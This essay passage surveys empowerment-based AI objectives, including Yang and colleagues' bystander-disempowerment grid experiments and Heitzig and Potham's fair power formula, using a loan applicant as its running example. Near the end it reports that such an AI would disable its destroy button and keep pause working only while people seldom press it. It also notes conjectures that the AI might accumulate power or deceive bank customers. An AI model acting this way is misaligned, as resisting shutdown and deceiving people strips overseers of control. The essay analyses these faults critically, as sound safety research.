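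Some systems make even simple corrections difficult. Rubel and colleagues describe how the Houston school district used software to rate its teachers by their students' test results, and removed some who scored poorly. Each teacher's score depended on everyone else's. The district refused to correct mistakes because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its schools, which might have changed other teachers' scores. A federal court found that this infringed the teachers' right to due process, since they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. A lender that scores each applicant separately would find it much harder to justify refusing a correction this way, because correcting Dana's file wouldn't change anyone else's score.

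## Can an AI system be built to protect people's options?

Some researchers are trying to design AI that keeps people's options open from the start, whereas a right to reasons or an appeal helps people only after a system has turned them down. These researchers need a quantity that a machine can calculate and try to increase, and many use one called empowerment.

### Measuring options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single drive that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its task, and suggested that having more influence over what happens next usually helps. People seem to value options this way too. In an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe that most of us would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

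Applied to a person, the formula is:

*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

- *A* is the sequence of actions the person takes over the next *n* steps.
- *S* is the state of the world after those steps, so far as the person can perceive it.
- *p*(*a*) is the probability that they choose each possible sequence.
- *I*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information between *A* and *S*, or how much you learn about the result by knowing the actions. It equals your uncertainty about *S* before you know the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

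Taking the maximum means using whichever *p*(*a*) gives the largest value, so the measure reflects what someone could do rather than what they are likely to do. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. A telephone line's capacity, for example, is the most information it can carry. Here the channel runs from a person's actions to later states of the world.

If the result of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can reach. Suppose Dana could end the year training as a nurse, working nights at the hospital, working in the warehouse or staying in her present job. These four outcomes give her log₂ 4 = 2 bits, where each bit is one yes-or-no choice. The nursing course and the hospital job both require a car, so the lender's refusal leaves her with two outcomes, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

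Options count for less when the person doesn't control the result. Dana's choice of whether to apply for the loan gives her 1 bit if applying always gets her one. If the lender decides each application by coin toss, the choice gives her about 0.32 bits, because applying improves her chances but doesn't guarantee a loan. If the lender always refuses her, the choice gives her 0 bits, because she ends up without a loan whatever she does. The borrowers whom Kothari and colleagues found to have no recourse are in this position.

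Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) explain in *Keep Your Options Open* that the number of steps, *n*, also matters because the measure detects only what a person's actions can reach within that time. If *n* covers only a week, the refusal might not reduce Dana's measured options at all. The paper also gives money in the bank as an example of something that increases a person's options, which is close to Cohen's view of money.

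### Helping without guessing what people want

Most AI assistants try to work out what the user wants, then help them get it. But they can guess wrongly, and people change their minds. An assistant that increases its user's options, or "empowerment", doesn't need to guess what the user wants, because extra options are useful for many different goals.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues tried this with coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Such assistants often write a long block of code that goes wrong halfway through, and the programmer has to repair it. Ellis and colleagues used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of human-written code was, then trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 90%, 90%, 80% and 30%, and the cut-off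 for their combined probability is 25%. The first three have a combined probability of about 65%, but adding the fourth lowers it to about 19%, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

In a study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them. The study was small and the training rule only approximates empowerment, but the results are evidence that an assistant can be more useful when it leaves the important choices to its users.

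### When helping one person limits another

Increasing one person's options can reduce somebody else's. If a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms, colleagues will find it harder to arrange their own work. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect bystander disempowerment.

The researchers studied this in simulated 5 × 5 grids containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each headed for a target square, and a new target appeared whenever they reached one. The researchers generated 400 layouts and trained assistants with two aims. Some tried to increase the user's empowerment, measured three steps ahead, while others inferred the user's target and helped them reach it. Neither aim took the bystander into account.

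To measure the harm, Yang and colleagues calculated the bystander's empowerment over a whole run with an assistant that acted at random, then subtracted the figure for the trained assistant. A positive result meant the trained assistant had disempowered the bystander. The table shows how often this happened in 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Aim: user's empowerment | Aim: user's target |
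|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants did this in several ways. One that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's target for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that would have freed them because the user had nothing to gain from it.

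The harm depended on the assistant's goal as well as its abilities. Assistants that could freeze the bystander caused disempowerment in far more layouts when they pursued the user's target than when they pursued empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants pursuing the target froze the bystander because they treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would wander about, so assistants using it may have had less reason to freeze them.

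The paper also proves a condition under which a bystander must lose overall. Suppose that, compared with the random assistant, the trained one takes ten more actions that help the user and take at least 0.2 bits each from the bystander. The bystander loses at least 2 bits from these actions, and is worse off overall if everything else the assistant does gives back at most 1.5 bits. The result is little more than arithmetic, but it explains why two assistants in the same layout can do different amounts of harm.

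The most obvious remedy is to have the assistant increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. Aiming for the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but users reached their targets significantly less often. The mathematics also doesn't determine how much weight each person should get, and the assistant has to know what actions every bystander can take.

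### Dana is a bystander

The user of hiring software is the recruiter, and the user of a credit model is the lender. Software that maximised the recruiter's empowerment might produce a long and varied shortlist, but it wouldn't count the options Dana lost. Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in chat transcripts and left this kind of harm to future research, along with the wider problem of AI narrowing the range of actions open to people.

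Applying the bystander measure to a lender requires choosing what to compare it with. A lender that always refuses Dana leaves her 0.32 bits worse off than one that decides by coin toss, but no worse off than having no lender at all. London and Heidari's conditions raised the same difficulty. In the simulations, an assistant that leaves someone trapped in a corner counts as harmful only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box.

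The joint aim also works badly for screening applicants. If everyone had equal weight, a lender with 1,000 applicants would be only one of 1,001 parties, so software that followed this aim might approve loans the lender couldn't afford. Job applicants' interests conflict with each other as well as with the employer's. An AI that protects options in these cases needs a rule for dividing them among the people involved.

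### A fair way to add up power

Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose such a rule in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They replace Klyubin and colleagues' measure with a goal-based one, partly inspired by Sen, which they build in stages.

A goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want. For each goal, the AI estimates the chance that the person would reach it if they tried, given the AI's plans. It reduces this figure, *C*, a little for every step of delay.

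A person's power in bits is *I* = log₂(sum of *C*^*ζ* over all goals), where *C* is the person's chance of reaching a goal and *ζ* is above 1, with 2 the natural choice. With *ζ* = 2, two goals that someone can certainly reach give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The AI therefore has a reason to offer a few dependable options instead of many doubtful ones.

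The total power of everyone at one moment is *P* = −log₂(sum of 2^(−*ξI*) over all people), where *I* is each person's power in bits and a higher *ξ* gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and *ξ* is 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so *P* is 0. If the AI takes away one person's bit, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, and *P* falls below 0 however much the other person gains.

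Long-term power is *L* = −log₂ E[(sum of *γ*^*k* × 2^(−*ηP*ₖ))^*ρ*], where *P*ₖ is total power *k* steps from now and E is the average over possible futures. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later power less weight. A higher *η* penalises swings in power, and a higher *ρ* penalises uncertainty. If *η* is 1 and we ignore discounting, two periods at 1 bit each give a higher *L* than one at 0 bits and one at 2.

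The AI is then more likely to choose an action the more long-term power it expects that action to give people. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to always pick the highest-scoring action, because the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power.

The formula limits how far powerful people can gain at the expense of weaker ones, but it doesn't rule such gains out. With *ξ* at 1, the AI could take away one of a person's 20 options if that gave five more to someone who already had 40. The formula also lets a large group of weak people gain at the expense of a smaller one, even if the losers fall below Nussbaum's minimums. In the town where a lender adopts a new model, 120 people gain access to loans and 40 lose it. Suppose a loan gives each of them 1 bit of power, and they have 0 bits without one. Each loser adds as much to the sum as each gainer removes, and there are more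 gainers than losers, so *P* rises whatever the value of *ξ*.

### What would such an AI do?

Heitzig and Potham prove that only formulas of roughly this shape satisfy their axioms, though they chose some details for simplicity or to encourage the behaviour they wanted. They also prove several results about highly simplified situations.

An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In one result, the best number of options is about (e^*β* − 1) / (*ζ* − 1), where *β* measures how reliably the person picks what they want. If *ζ* and *β* are both 2, that is about six options.

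Another example is an AI deciding whether to check an instruction before obeying it. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay lowers their score for getting what they want by 1%. If the AI obeys immediately, the score is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, but asking for a second lowers it slightly, so the AI should ask once.

The AI would also make binding promises about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. The student who hoped to work for Vaassen's imaginary government could then choose her courses knowing how GOV-1 would treat them.

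There is much less evidence from simulations. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. The grid had only one person in it, so the experiment couldn't test whether the formula shares power fairly.

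Heitzig and Potham also conjecture that the AI would follow helpful social norms and usually divide resources equally, but that it would do some things people may not want. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them reach their goals. To prevent a run on a bank, for example, it might tell every customer that nobody else was withdrawing money. Even if that kept everyone's options open, it would violate the non-manipulation standard, though Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that would discourage such deception.

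### Trivial options and mistaken models

Both measures can count options that hardly matter. A driver choosing between 16 parking spaces has 4 bits, twice as many as Dana had when choosing between four ways to spend the year. Klyubin and colleagues accept this about their measure. In one of their examples, an animal living in total darkness can make a flash and see it, and the measure counts this ability whether or not it is useful.

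Heitzig and Potham's axioms require every goal to count equally, so their formula has the same problem that Pattanaik and Xu found with counting options. They recognise that people can describe some goals in many more variations than others, which would distort the total. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. This avoids the need to list goals, but someone still has to decide how finely the AI's model divides up the world. If the model records parking spaces but not whether Dana can see a doctor, the AI will protect parking but not her access to a doctor.

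They also suggest giving more weight to goals that people seem to have. That would help with the parking spaces, but the AI would again be guessing what people want, and it could repeat the mistake of the job site that learned from Dana's clicks.

The fair objective is also weak because it relies on a model of how people would behave if they had each goal. If the AI underestimates how reliably Dana chooses and sets her *β* at 1 instead of 2, the number of options it treats as best for her falls from about six to about two. She would lose about four options because of a judgement about her competence that she might never see. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a model could be convenient but wrong, and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

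Apart from the work on the coding assistant, the experiments took place in tiny artificial worlds, and none involved lending or hiring. A researcher can calculate everything a bystander could do in three steps on a 5 × 5 grid, but nobody can list everything Dana might do with a car in the next year.

### How much of the capability standard does this capture?

Both empowerment and Sen's idea of capability count opportunities that a person doesn't use, so someone who is fasting scores higher than someone who is starving. The measures can also reflect differences in what people can do with the same resources, so a good model would show that the same loan adds far less to Priya's options than to Dana's.

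Using possible goals also partly protects against adaptive preferences. If Dana gives up on nursing, the nursing course still adds to her score as long as she could complete it if she tried.

But neither measure contains anything like Nussbaum's list. Heitzig and Potham avoided one because an AI would need a deep understanding of human life to apply it, and because people have trouble agreeing on such lists. So their AI isn't specifically designed to make sure that Dana can reach a doctor before it improves her choice of weekend trips. An engineer could add a rule that nobody may fall below certain minimums, but people would then have to decide on the minimums.

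### A generous doorkeeper

Suppose an AI that follows the fair objective takes over all the lending, hiring and housing decisions in Dana's town. It offers residents more opportunities than the old institutions did, shares them widely and explains in advance how it will respond to applications. Pettit would still ask who could stop the AI if its behaviour changed, because the residents might be in the same position as the slave with a kindly master.

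The formula doesn't account for this problem, because it calculates each person's chances from what the AI plans to do. If four outcomes are open to Dana, and the AI could close two of them tomorrow but doesn't plan to, she still has 2 bits. Carter and Kramer would probably accept that figure if the risk were negligible.

A republican version could calculate her power from the worst thing the AI could still do, which would give her 1 bit. The AI could then raise her score by binding itself not to close the other two outcomes. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper similarly assumes that people prepare for the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out, but it uses that assumption only to predict their behaviour, not to measure their power. Even the republican version would need someone outside the AI to enforce the AI's promises.

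Heitzig and Potham's own result about switching the AI off best illustrates the problem. They consider an AI that can decide whether its pause and destroy buttons work. In most cases it would disable the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently remove the options it gives people. It would usually leave the pause button working, but not if people were too likely to press it. In one example, the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits. If there is also a real chance that the person would destroy the AI, it leaves the pause button working only while the chance of the person pressing that button at each step is below about one in 11.

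Heitzig and Potham might not count this as a fault, since the AI disables a button only when it calculates that doing so will give people more power. But people don't control a machine if they can pause it only as long as they rarely want to. The designers could wire the buttons so that the AI couldn't disable them, and the town could decide who was allowed to press them, but neither decision would come from the formula.
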